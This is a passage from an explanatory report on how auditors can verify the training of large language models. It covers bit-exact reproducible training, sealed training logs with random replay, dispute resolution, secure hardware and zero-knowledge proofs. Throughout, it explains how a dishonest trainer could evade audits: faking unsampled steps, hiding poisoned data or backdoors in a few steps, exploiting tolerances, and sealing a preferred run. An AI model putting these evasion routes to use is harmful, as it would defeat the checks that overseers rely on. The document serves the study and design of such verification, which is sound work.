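On ordinary web text, 99.2% of the results of matrix multiplications were small enough that adding the terms in any order would give the exact answer. But in attention and in nearly all the calculations of weight gradients, CertiSum skips the fast method and uses exact arithmetic from the start. As a result, exact kernels do 46–68% of the matrix arithmetic in a training step.

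To test the method, Rhyner and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200 chips. They used one GPU and then four of each type, and trained on web text and on computer code. The loss at every step and the hashes of the final weights and optimizer values were identical across chips and GPU counts. In a second test, on AMD chips only, they changed the number of GPUs or the division of work every 40 steps, and the result still matched an uninterrupted run on one GPU.

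Each run in the first test covered about 820,000 tokens, or roughly eight books. The test's four-GPU layout did not split any sums between GPUs, so no single experiment combined a change of manufacturer with the hardest kind of layout change. The mathematics covers that combination if a chip's matrix circuits never round a result that fits in 24 bits, which someone has to check for each new chip.

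CertiSum made training steps 11.8–60.5% longer with large inputs and up to 77.3% longer with small ones. The baseline was the researchers' own 4-bit program with the exactness removed. They timed models with 8 to 14 billion weights on one to four AMD GPUs and did not measure the overhead on NVIDIA chips. Computer code took 16–22% longer to process than web text because more of its sums had to be handled exactly.

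With large inputs, CertiSum took between 81% and 100% as long as the faster of two ordinary programs that use BF16, the common 16-bit format. A lab that now trains in BF16 could switch to CertiSum without losing time, provided that 4-bit training gives it a good enough model. A lab already training in 4 bits would lose some of the time it saved by moving from BF16.

### OPEN-1B

OPEN-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026, came from the longest training run whose results match bit for bit across different makes of processor. Donaghy and colleagues call it the first fully auditable open-source language model. Anyone can download the data, code and checkpoints, replay a training step on a single computer, and compare the result with the published hash.

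OPEN-1B depends on RepOps, Gensyn's library of mathematical operations, which gives identical results on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. RepOps adds numbers in a fixed order and always rounds a product before adding it to something else. Where the processors differ, it matches the least capable one. For example, Apple's GPUs treat very small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other processors do the same. Each random number depends only on the seed and its place in the sequence, so every processor generates the same one. Some software on NVIDIA GPUs replaces a ÷ b with a × (1/b), which can change the last digit, so every machine now multiplies by a precomputed value of 1/b.

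The training data is a single numbered sequence of windows, each 4,097 tokens long. With R GPUs numbered from 0, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when m is divided by R. For example, window 60 goes to GPU 12 if there are 48 GPUs and to GPU 28 if there are 32. Each training step uses the same windows in both cases.

The 48 GPUs sat in six servers. Within each server, the software adds the GPUs' gradients in numerical order. It then combines the six servers' totals, s_1 to s_6, in fixed pairs:

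total = ((s_1 + s_2) + (s_3 + s_4)) + (s_5 + s_6)

A single computer can exactly repeat a training step that ran on many GPUs. It does each GPU's work in turn, adds the results in the same order, and updates the weights. It needs to keep only a few partial totals at a time, so it doesn't need the memory of a whole cluster.

Donaghy and colleagues trained the model, which has 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps over 29.5 days. After every step, the software hashed the data, weights, optimizer values and gradients. Engineering problems interrupted the run, which the team completed in seven parts. After each restart, the software repeated some steps from the previous part, and the team used the hashes to confirm that the results matched. A rule set in advance made the software skip five steps whenever a gradient became too large, which happened twice. An auditor can replay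 a rule like this, unlike an engineer's decision to skip some data.

Without hashing, RepOps took 6.8 times as long as well-tuned PyTorch on one server, and 5.2 times as long on six. The gap narrowed partly because the six servers communicated over a slow network, which made PyTorch less efficient. Hashing added about six seconds to each step. With hashing, the six servers processed 169,400 tokens a second, while PyTorch processed 1,136,000, which is 6.7 times as fast. At PyTorch's speed, the training would have taken about four days. Donaghy and colleagues plan to move the hashing onto the GPUs, which they expect to eliminate nearly all of the time it adds.

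Even these figures depend on OPEN-1B doing most of its matrix arithmetic with 8-bit whole numbers, a faster format than the BF16 used in the PyTorch version. When RepOps also used BF16, it was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one server. The 8-bit format made the model somewhat worse, with a loss about 0.2 higher than in a BF16 run of the same recipe. It also made training unstable in two ways that the team had to diagnose and fix. OPEN-1B averaged 50.1 on a set of ten standard tests, against 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size that was trained on ten times as much data.

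At the speed Gensyn measured, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step of the run and 2.4 years to replay them all. Gensyn therefore wants volunteers to share the work, each certifying some of the steps. It released a checkpoint for every hundredth step, so checking the last step before a checkpoint means replaying all 100 steps since the previous one. That would take about a day on an H100 and much longer on most home computers.

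The final hash proves the model's whole training history only if somebody has honestly checked every step. A step that nobody has replayed could have used a few undeclared, poisoned documents. An auditor who checks only a sample of the steps can estimate how likely it is that the history is accurate, but can't prove it.

Volunteers also have to trust RepOps, which Gensyn describes as proprietary. If the library contained an error or a hidden change, the trainer and the volunteers would both reproduce it, and their hashes would still match. Matching hashes from a second library, written independently to the same rules, would be much better evidence. Rhyner and colleagues add that Gensyn claims the method works for any number of GPUs but reports no replay on a different number than the original run used.

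The largest gap for safety claims is that OPEN-1B covers only pretraining. It has no safety fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether a trainer could make those stages equally repeatable. Its small scale is also a problem. OPEN-1B has about 1/250 as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B and used 48 GPUs instead of 16,384. Its method of combining gradients between servers also slows down as the cluster grows. It took 1.13 times as long as NVIDIA's standard method with two servers and 3.54 times as long with six, so a frontier trainer would need a faster method.

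### The bill for a $100 million run

The table shows how much each overhead would add to the cost of a training run that normally costs $100 million, assuming the whole cost rises in proportion to computing time.

| Method | What can change without changing the bits | Largest published test | Reported overhead | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | Nothing in the cluster, though batches can vary | Models with up to 1.6 trillion weights | "Minimal" | Unknown |
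| Megatron Core, as cited by Rhyner and colleagues | Nothing | 8-bit and 4-bit training | 2% | $2 million |
| Fixed kernels, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Nothing | 7 billion weights, 8 GPUs | 1.6–8.2% | $1.6–8.2 million |
| The same with tensor parallelism | Nothing | None; an estimate | Perhaps another 6–10% | Perhaps another $6–10 million |
| DASH, Qiang and colleagues | Nothing | Single layers of several models | About 5% faster than an older deterministic method | Reduces the cost of determinism |
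| CertiSum, Rhyner and colleagues | The layout and the make of chip | 8 billion weights for 200 steps; speed tests up to 14 billion | 11.8–60.5% with large inputs | $12–60 million |
| OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues | The make of processor and, by design, the layout | 1.61 billion weights, 48 GPUs, a full pretraining run | 5.2–6.8 times as long | $420–580 million |

These figures are not directly comparable, mainly because each team chose a different baseline. CertiSum's overhead is relative to a 4-bit program that the same researchers wrote, and it would be higher against a faster one. OPEN-1B's is relative to well-tuned PyTorch in a different number format. The chips, text lengths and networks also differed. Multiplying the percentages by a trainer's own budget would therefore give only a rough idea of the scale.

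The conversion into dollars is crude too. Published estimates of what a run costs may include staff, whose pay doesn't rise in proportion to computing time. But the table leaves out the cost of delay and of the engineers who would write the new kernels. A run that normally takes 54 days would take about four days longer with an overhead of 8.2%, and about a month longer with an overhead of 60.5%. At 5.2 times the normal length, it would take more than nine months, by which time a competitor might have released a better model.

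Run-to-run repeatability is practical for a frontier trainer today, but the stronger grades mostly are not. Of the methods in the table, only those that keep the same machines in the same arrangement stay within the single-digit percentage overhead that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set as their limit. Tensor parallelism might push even those methods over it.

The auditor could take on some of the cost instead. Yang and colleagues worked out by experiment how NVIDIA's closed matrix-multiplication library orders its sums. They wrote an open version that matched it bit for bit on three types of NVIDIA GPU, apart from a bug they found in the original. If someone did the same for every other operation, and got the copies to run on other makes of chip, the trainer could work at close to full speed. The auditor would reproduce the trainer's arithmetic slowly on independent hardware, and only for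 the steps it wanted to check. Even if this ran ten times slower than the original training, checking 1% of a $100 million run would cost about $10 million.

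## How can an auditor check a run without repeating all of it?

An auditor who replays 1% of a training run learns something about the other 99% only if the trainer couldn't predict which 1% it would be. Methods for auditing part of a run therefore require the trainer to commit to its whole record before steps are randomly selected for replay.

### Commit, log, seal, draw, replay

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, describe a recent version of the procedure, designed for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model. With small changes it would also suit an auditor and a frontier trainer:

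1. **Commit.** Before training, the trainer publishes a commitment to the data, the settings and the starting state.
2. **Log.** After every step, the trainer's software records hashes of the training state and the batch, along with figures such as the loss. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so nobody can later change, drop or reorder an entry without changing all the entries after it. Every so often, the software also saves a full checkpoint.
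3. **Seal.** At the end, the trainer publishes hashes that cover the whole log and the final weights, and the auditor confirms receipt.
4. **Draw.** The auditor picks steps using a random number that did not exist when the trainer sealed the log.
5. **Replay.** For each chosen step, the trainer hands over the last checkpoint before it and the data used since. The auditor checks these against the sealed hashes, re-runs the steps and compares the results. A mismatch or a missing file means that the trainer has failed.

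Xia and colleagues would take the random number from drand, a public service that regularly publishes new ones, and hash it together with the sealed log to get the list of steps to check. Anyone can then repeat the draw, and a friendly auditor can't warn the trainer in advance which steps will be checked. The trainer must also be allowed to seal only one log. Otherwise it could seal several versions, wait for the random number, and hand over one whose false steps the draw had missed.

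If a trainer knew which 10 of 200 steps the auditor would replay, it could compute those honestly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own design can leak the draw more gradually. To save disk space, the trainer seals each epoch (one pass through the data) separately, the auditor draws from that epoch, and the trainer deletes every checkpoint the auditor didn't pick. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the auditor has announced ten checks in total, the trainer can count them and, after the tenth, fabricate the rest of the run without risk. The paper suggests checking every stretch of training with the same fixed probability, so that the trainer can learn nothing about later draws from past ones.

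A frontier trainer would also want to delete checkpoints because they are so large. One checkpoint of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, including its optimizer values, takes up about 5 terabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers.

Saving only the weights would take a third of the space, but an auditor couldn't replay anything from them. Suppose an optimizer keeps a running average m of the gradients and updates a single weight w like this:

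m_{t+1} = 0.9 m_t + g_t

w_{t+1} = w_t − 0.1 m_{t+1}

If the weight is 1 and the gradient is 0.2, the next weight is 0.98 when m starts at 0, and 0.89 when m starts at 1. An auditor who has only the weight can't tell which is right. If the log hasn't fixed m, a dishonest trainer can choose the value that makes the replay produce the result it wants. The rest of the training state matters in the same way, so Xia and colleagues save all of it in every checkpoint, along with the current point in the learning-rate schedule.

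Nguyen and colleagues point out that a trainer could seal stretches from one run and deliver the model from another. To prevent this, the auditor checks that each stretch ends in the state where the next one begins, and that the last one ends with the delivered weights, using only the hashes. *OVIG* (2026) avoids the problem by having the trainer commit to a single ordered list of states, in which the end of one stretch and the start of the next are the same entry.

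### Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data

The idea of replaying parts of a training run came from outside AI safety. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed it to help a company prove that it had trained a model someone else claimed to own, and to help people who spread training over untrusted computers check that each one had done its share. The trainer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them, and the verifier re-runs some of the stretches between checkpoints. The paper assumes a cheat who wants to produce a convincing record with less work than training takes.

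The same training step gives slightly different weights on different hardware, so the verifier accepts a result that is close enough. Srivastava and colleagues recount that later researchers showed that a cheat could exploit this tolerance to forge records that pass, sometimes with less computation than honest training takes.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied the idea to arms-control-style policy. AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory, and an inspector could later demand records showing how training had produced them. Governments would also monitor chip sales so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

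A government that wants to deceive an inspector may accept a forgery that takes more computing than the original run. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore set a stricter goal, Proof-of-Training-Data, under which the record should hold up against any forger with a feasible amount of computing. They don't claim to have reached it, and describe their methods as an opening proposal.

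A forger benefits from choosing the starting weights, which it can place close to the weights it wants to end with. It also benefits from designing or reordering documents so that they push the weights in a particular direction. Choi and colleagues take away both choices by computing the random seed from the data:

s = H( H(d_1) ∥ H(d_2) ∥ … ∥ H(d_a) ∥ r )

Here d_1 to d_a are the documents, and r is a number the trainer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one letter in one document completely changes both, so the trainer can't tailor a document to the weights the model will have when it trains on that document. The method requires a finished dataset before training starts, so it doesn't work for reinforcement learning.

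Choi and colleagues also found a way to check every stretch of a run without retraining. A language model does slightly better on text that it has just seen, and the advantage fades as training goes on. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they measure

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

If the trainer used the document at the point in training it claims, M should rise sharply at the next checkpoint. The auditor only has to run the model on a sample of documents, which takes much less computation than training it. With a 1% sample, the memorization and seed tests together take 1.3% as much computation as the original training. In experiments on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, the tests detected fake checkpoints that the researchers had made by blending two real ones, and flagged runs that skipped even a small part of the declared data.

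The test can't find extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tried the test on runs with added sequences and found that it didn't detect them reliably. This is a serious gap for safety claims such as "We removed every document about nerve agents", which is false if the run used such documents without listing them. Retraining a stretch of the run reveals even small additions, but only if the auditor picks a stretch that contains them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches, so it can't rule out a backdoor.

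### When the trainer disputes the result

An auditor can also be wrong or dishonest. If the auditor reports a mismatch and the trainer denies it, a court or a foreign government needs a way to decide between them without repeating the training run. Optimistic verification accepts the trainer's result unless somebody challenges it, and allows each challenge to be judged with little computation.

In the version by Srivastava and colleagues, the auditor repeats the entire run, and both sides put hashes of their checkpoints into a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they compare the hashes at the halfway point. If those match, the runs diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first. They keep halving the range until they reach two neighbouring checkpoints, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints. A judge then has to re-run only the training between those two.

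This works only if honest parties get the same bits, but the auditor may own a different type of GPU, which can produce slightly different results. Srivastava and colleagues have both sides calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the model, which removes most of the differences. A few remain where a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. If the two sides were rounding to whole numbers, for example, the trainer's GPU might get 2.4999 and round to 2, while the auditor's got 2.5001 and rounded to 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, in this case down, and the auditor rounds the same way.

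The trainer records a rounding direction only near the halfway points and a neutral mark elsewhere, because recording a direction everywhere would cause errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both round to 2, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 1.

With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for GPT-2 and for an image model with 23 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Storage is the main obstacle to using the method on larger runs. The auditor needed at most about 25 of the recorded directions per step on average, but nobody can predict which ones, so the trainer has to store them all. For GPT-2, they took up about 18 megabytes for a step on 512 tokens. At that rate, a run on 15 trillion tokens would fill more than 500 petabytes, even for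 such a small model. Frontier trainers would also lose the speed they gain from 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

A dishonest trainer has a little freedom in what it records, because the auditor will accept either rounding direction wherever the two GPUs' results fall on opposite sides of a halfway point. With n such cases there are up to 2^n acceptable models, and a trainer who knows the auditor's GPU could pick the one it prefers. But all of these models come from the declared data and settings, so Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice this way. They leave a full analysis to later work.

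Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, narrow a dispute down much further. A customer hires two or more trainers to do the same job with RepOps, the reproducible arithmetic that Gensyn later used for OPEN-1B. If their results differ, a referee with very little computing power finds out who is wrong. For a run of a million steps, it could go like this:

1. Each trainer sends the hashes of 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee looks for the first one that differs, which narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps.
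2. Both trainers re-run those 10,000 steps and send 100 new hashes, which narrows it to 100 steps. After one more round, a single step remains.
3. Each trainer sends hashes that cover every operation in that step, including its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
4. If the trainers disagree about what the operation was or what went into it, the earlier hashes show who is right. If they disagree only about what came out, the referee does the calculation.

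With 100 checkpoints, each trainer re-runs about 1% of the job. With 20, it would re-run just under 6% but store a fifth as much. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The customer gets the right result as long as one of the trainers is honest. If they are all dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong result, and if they agree on the same wrong result, there won't be a dispute. The customer also pays for the training at least twice, which is too expensive for a frontier run. Arun and colleagues tested their arithmetic only on single GPUs, with models of up to 8 billion weights.

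I think the most promising use of Verde at the frontier is between states.

If an inspector reports that a replayed step doesn't match and the trainer's government denies it, a third country could settle the dispute by repeating one operation, and would see only a small part of the model.

### How many steps are enough?

Suppose a run has N steps, of which k are bad, meaning that honest replay would not reproduce them. The auditor draws s steps at random. There are C(N, s) ways to choose s steps out of N, and C(N − k, s) of them avoid every bad step. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

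P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

Suppose a run has 200 steps, 5 of them bad, and an auditor checks 10 chosen at random. The first check misses the bad steps with probability 195/200, the second with 194/199, and so on down to 186/191 for the tenth. The product is about 0.77, so the auditor has a 23% chance of catching at least one bad step. That chance is 5% if there is one bad step and 41% if there are ten.

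For a run of a million steps, the same formula gives the number of checks that an auditor needs for a 95% chance of detection:

| Bad steps | Share of the run | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 950,000 |
| 10 | 0.001% | about 259,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 300 |

When many steps are bad, the number of steps the auditor needs to check is roughly three divided by the fraction that are bad, however long the run is. Sampling therefore catches some lies better than others. A trainer that exaggerates how much training it did, or skips work to save money, has to falsify a large part of the run to gain anything. If it skips 1% of the steps, 300 checks will probably expose it.

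Hiding forbidden data takes far fewer steps. In a million-step run on 15 trillion tokens, each step uses 15 million tokens, or about 150 books. A trainer could fit 0.001% of its data into ten steps, and the auditor would need to check 259,000 steps to have a 95% chance of finding one of them. A backdoor may need only a few hundred documents, which would easily fit into one step. To have the same chance of finding that step, the auditor would have to replay nearly the whole run.

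Nguyen and colleagues tested sampling on very small models, with at most 500,000 weights. Some of their simulated trainers stopped early and filled in the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of earlier figures. With ten checks, between 31% and 49% of those who faked a tenth of the run went undetected, depending on the type of model. In theory, at most 35% should go undetected (0.9^10), and 29 checks would lower that limit to below 5%. Also with ten checks, 2–4% of those who faked 30% of the run went undetected, and none of those who faked half did.

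They also ran three statistical detectors on the reported figures, such as losses and gradient sizes. None could distinguish invented runs from real ones much better than chance. A plausible loss curve is therefore poor evidence that anyone did the training.

### The cost of reaching a step

Checking one training step usually requires computing more than one step. If the trainer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, an auditor who wants to check step 7,350 has to start from the checkpoint at 7,300 and replay 50 steps. The average check also takes about 50 steps, so 3,000 checks take about 150,000 steps, or 15% of a million-step run. If the run cost $100 million and the auditor works as efficiently as the trainer, the checks would cost about $15 million.

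More frequent checkpoints reduce the computing needed for replay but take more storage. With a checkpoint every 20 steps, the same 3,000 checks would take about 3% of the run's computing. But a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would then produce about 240 petabytes of checkpoints, compared with about 49 petabytes at one every 100 steps. At one every 1,000 steps, the auditor would replay about two-thirds of the run, even if it replayed each stretch only once. Sealing the run in stages and deleting the checkpoints the auditor didn't draw would avoid most of the storage.

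The auditor can also compare the log with each step replayed on the way to the chosen one. If a trainer scattered 1,000 bad steps evenly over the run, replaying about 30 whole stretches of 100 steps, or 0.3% of the run's computing, would give the auditor a 95% chance of catching at least one. But the trainer chooses where to put the bad steps, and if it packed them into ten stretches, the auditor would again have to replay 15% or more of the run.

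Liu and Sharma shift most of the work to the trainer. Their software makes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of steps on the trainer's own machines while training continues. The auditor only has to check the resulting certificate. On a model with 2 billion weights, the software made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. They report near-certain detection when the amount of altered data is one that earlier research had found harmful, but they spread the alterations evenly over the run. A single bad step would have only about a 1% chance of being replayed.

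The method also relies on the trainer's computers to run the checking software. Liu and Sharma scramble the software's code and assume that the trainer can't forge or modify it. That assumption may be reasonable for the public leaderboard of academic models they built, but a treaty partner would want at least secure hardware.

### Looking where the log looks odd

Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the number of checks by concentrating on suspicious steps. They score every step by how unusual its loss change and weight update size are, then assign about 80% of the checks to the top 15% of steps and choose the rest at random. Because the trainer supplies these figures, the auditor uses the score only to choose which steps to check, and replays each chosen step to determine whether it passes.

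They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned for 100 steps with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. In separate runs they planted different kinds of bad steps, and worked out how many checks would give a 90% chance of drawing at least one:

| Planted fault | Bad steps among the top 15% | Checks, purely random | Checks, guided by the score | Change in audit time |
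|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high in 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate four times too high in 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Update skipped in 5 steps | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The savings are real but depend on knowledge that an auditor wouldn't have. Xia and colleagues calculated the number of checks from the positions of the planted faults, then timed audits of that size on an honest run. A dishonest trainer can also read the paper and cheat in a way that doesn't stand out, or report smoother figures. Auditors should therefore rely mainly on randomly chosen checks and use guided checks as an extra.

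The replay results matter more for the feasibility of audits. All 2,100 replayed fine-tuning steps matched the originals to the last bit. The replays covered 900 steps each on models with 7 and 8 billion weights and 300 steps on one with 14 billion, using the same type of GPU and the same software as the original runs.

They also ran a complete audit of a 100-step run on the 7-billion-weight model, in which they had planted two false reports and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps and accepted the first seven. On the eighth, the log recorded the size of the weight update as zero, but the replay gave about 0.085, so the auditor rejected the run. Sampling doesn't save much on short runs like this. The auditor had to replay 34 steps to check eight, so the audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

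Hashing and saving checkpoints added less than 1% to the training time of that model. Making the arithmetic deterministic added most of the 13–50% total overhead, which grew with the length of the texts. That is far more than the 1.6–8.2% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured on a model of similar size, so the overhead evidently depends heavily on the hardware and on how well the software is tuned.

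### Exact matching or a tolerance?

With exact matching, the auditor compares hashes, and any difference at all is a failure. With a tolerance, the auditor measures how far the replay ends from the recorded weights. Nguyen and colleagues use

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the recorded start of the stretch, w′ its recorded end and ŵ the end that the auditor reaches. The bars stand for distance. A perfect match gives 0, and if the recorded weights never moved from the start, e is 1.

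Honest trainers can pass an audit more easily if it tolerates some numerical difference between the original run and the replay. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for auditing fine-tuning that allows a numerical margin for differences between machines and uses hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the record. It runs on ordinary hardware and needs no special kernels. *OVIG* does not require identical bits either. Its auditors replay a stretch of training, then compare the gradients at the replayed end with those at the recorded end.

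It is hard to decide how much error to allow. Nguyen and colleagues replayed stretches of the auditor's own honest run and set the limit to at least ten times the largest error they saw. For their image classifier, the limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one case, a trainer who had computed only 35 of the 50 steps in a stretch passed with an error of 0.58 because the limit was 0.65. Yet the same check rejected about 3% of honest runs of that classifier.

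A tolerance also lets small changes add up. Suppose the limit is 1% and the run has 10,000 stretches. A trainer that nudges every stretch by just under 1% in the same direction would move the weights about as much as 100 stretches of training. Every stretch would pass, so the auditor wouldn't catch this even by replaying the entire run. With exact matching, each extra replay improves the chance of detection, and replaying everything would find any step that doesn't follow from the record.

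Even with exact matching, a dishonest trainer can falsify steps that no auditor selects for checking, or poison the dataset before committing to it. It can also train a model in secret and present the result as the random starting weights of the declared run, unless the auditor recomputes those weights from the seed. Or it can complete several runs with different seeds and seal only the one it prefers. Nguyen and colleagues propose that trainers post each attempt they want verified to a permanent public record before training starts, but the proposal deliberately excludes earlier experiments.

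An auditor who has the same type of machines as the trainer should insist on exact matching, at least for fine-tuning and for the last part of pretraining, where a small undeclared change could do the most damage. The trainer would then have to catch errors from faulty chips during the run.

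## Can a lab prove how it trained a model without revealing data and weights?

A lab cannot yet prove how it trained a frontier model without revealing the data and weights. It could already let an auditor replay parts of a training run on its premises, and researchers have proved single steps of a light form of fine-tuning without exposing the model or the data. Nobody has done the same for the full training of a large language model.

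Sampling does little to protect the weights. An auditor who replays one step in a million sees a millionth of the data, but has to load the whole checkpoint. Late in a run, that checkpoint is nearly the finished model, and anyone who copies it can run the model or train away its safeguards. Shavit therefore required that, under compute monitoring, the trainer never hand over its raw training records. ReplayAudit, the sealed-log procedure by Xia and colleagues, instead lets the auditor inspect the model, the checkpoints and the data. A frontier lab would agree to that only if it trusted the auditor a great deal.

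There are three ways around the problem, and each asks the verifier to trust something different.

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | What leaves the lab | Largest published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor inside the lab | The lab's machines and the auditor | The auditor's report | Exact replay of fine-tuning steps, 14 billion weights |
| Secure hardware | The chip's maker, and that nobody has broken into the chip | A report signed by the chip | Sampled checks of fine-tuning, 14 billion weights |
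| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | A short proof that anyone can check | One step of light fine-tuning, 13 billion weights |

### An auditor inside the lab

The simplest method is to audit the training at the lab, so that the data and weights never leave. After the lab has sealed its training log, the auditor picks steps at random, replays them on the lab's own machines and takes away only the result. A lab that already trains deterministically could agree to this now. The auditor can also search the data for a forbidden subject, read the fine-tuning examples and ask engineers about odd entries in the log.

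The machines are the weak point. A dishonest lab could install software that looks up the recorded hash of step 7,350 and displays it without computing anything. Auditors could make this harder by bringing their own replay code and checking small pieces of the result on a laptop that the lab has never touched. Xia and colleagues cite Hawkeye, a 2026 program that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA's GPUs on an ordinary processor. A single number in such a result may be the sum of 16,000 products, which a laptop can work out almost instantly. (The laptop would have to stay at the lab afterwards, because it would hold fragments of the weights.)

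The auditor still depends on the lab's honesty about anything outside the sealed log, such as an undeclared fine-tuning job on a second cluster. Xia and colleagues' guarantee also doesn't cover harmful data that the trainer openly committed to, or collusion between the trainer and the auditor. The risk of collusion matters to outside parties such as foreign governments, which would be unlikely to trust an auditor the lab had chosen. Under a treaty, the replay could move to the jointly secured computers that Baker and colleagues propose, but these have yet to be built, and the lab would have to let its weights leave its premises.

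### Secure hardware

Secure hardware replaces the auditor's word with a chip's signature. Most servers contain a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a small chip that stores keys and keeps a record of the software that the machine has started. In a measured boot, each program hashes the next one before starting it, and the TPM combines that hash with the value it already holds:

r_new = H(r_old ∥ H(program))

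Software can add to this record but can't reset it without restarting the machine. If someone installs a doctored driver, the record's final value changes. The TPM signs that value with a key that never leaves the chip, and the verifier compares it with the value that approved software would produce.

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and Mithril Security, a startup, used this to record how a model was fine-tuned. Their system, AICert, ran on rented GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It measured the software on the machine, then signed a record that tied hashes of the training code and data to a hash of the resulting weights. Larkfield's imaginary SBOM included no independent evidence of this link.

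In describing AICert, Aguirre and Millet call its record "unforgeable", which is too strong for a system that no third party had audited. AICert covered only fine-tuning on data that was publicly available online. It also used a virtual TPM, in which the cloud company's software performs the chip's functions, so the verifier has to trust Microsoft too. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also list poisoned data among the problems they had yet to address.

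A TPM doesn't stop the machine's owner from reading or changing its memory later. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is meant to prevent that. The processor encrypts a region of memory, blocks the operating system and the owner from accessing it, and signs a report of the code running inside. A lab and an auditor could agree on a checking program, run it in an enclave with the lab's weights, and release only a "pass" or "fail".

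Large models don't fit in enclaves, however. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports that fine-tuning a fairly small image model entirely inside an ordinary processor's enclave took 31 times as long as usual. GPU enclaves are emerging, but support varies between types of chip, and the researchers consider it impractical to fine-tune a large model entirely inside one. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, NVIDIA's version also lacks both the interface and the speed needed to hash the data that GPUs in the same server exchange.

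*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes AFTUNE, a system that trains a model outside an enclave and later checks samples of the training inside one. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so with blocks of 4 layers by 8 steps, an 800-step run makes 800 blocks. The company doing the fine-tuning stores the values that cross the edges of each block and sends hashes of them to its customer. After training, the customer chooses some blocks, and an enclave in the company's data centre recomputes them one by one without revealing the weights to the customer.

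AFTUNE made fine-tuning take 11–28% longer for a model with 14 billion weights and 18–36% longer for one with 8 billion. Checking one block of the larger model took between 30 seconds and two minutes. Storage is a bigger obstacle, since 2,048 training examples produced at least 179 gigabytes of records for the larger model. At that rate, a million examples would produce about 87 terabytes.

A customer who is mainly worried about poisoned data can check just the blocks with the first layers, where the data enter the model. This works because the customer supplied the data and hashed them beforehand. A frontier lab supplies its own data, so the same check would show only that the lab used the data it had committed to.

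AFTUNE's numerical tolerance gives a dishonest company limited room to tamper with a model. In tests, planting backdoors by altering weights directly required changes orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding differences, though many small changes could still add up.

The main objection to all these systems is that the chip itself might be compromised, and AFTUNE leaves attacks on the enclave out of scope. A signed report can be trusted only if the signing key stays secret. The chip's maker, or a government that can give the maker orders, might be able to sign a false report, and so might a lab that extracted the key from the chip. Researchers have extracted keys from commercial enclaves before, and a lab has unsupervised access to its own machines for years.

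A regulator might accept these risks, especially if the chip maker is under its jurisdiction, but a treaty partner could not, because only a handful of companies make such chips and their designs are secret. Baker and colleagues want open designs that both sides can study, and a way to scan a finished chip and confirm it matches the design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new chips good enough for verification would take six to ten years to reach data centres, and that open designs would take longer.

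### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball, and Ben, who is colour-blind, thinks they are identical. Ben holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, swaps the balls or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

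Random questions can also make a long calculation cheap to check. Suppose a lab claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives C (semicolons separate the rows):

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The auditor picks random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and compares two short calculations:

A(Br) = A(17, 23) = (63, 143)

Cr = (63, 143)

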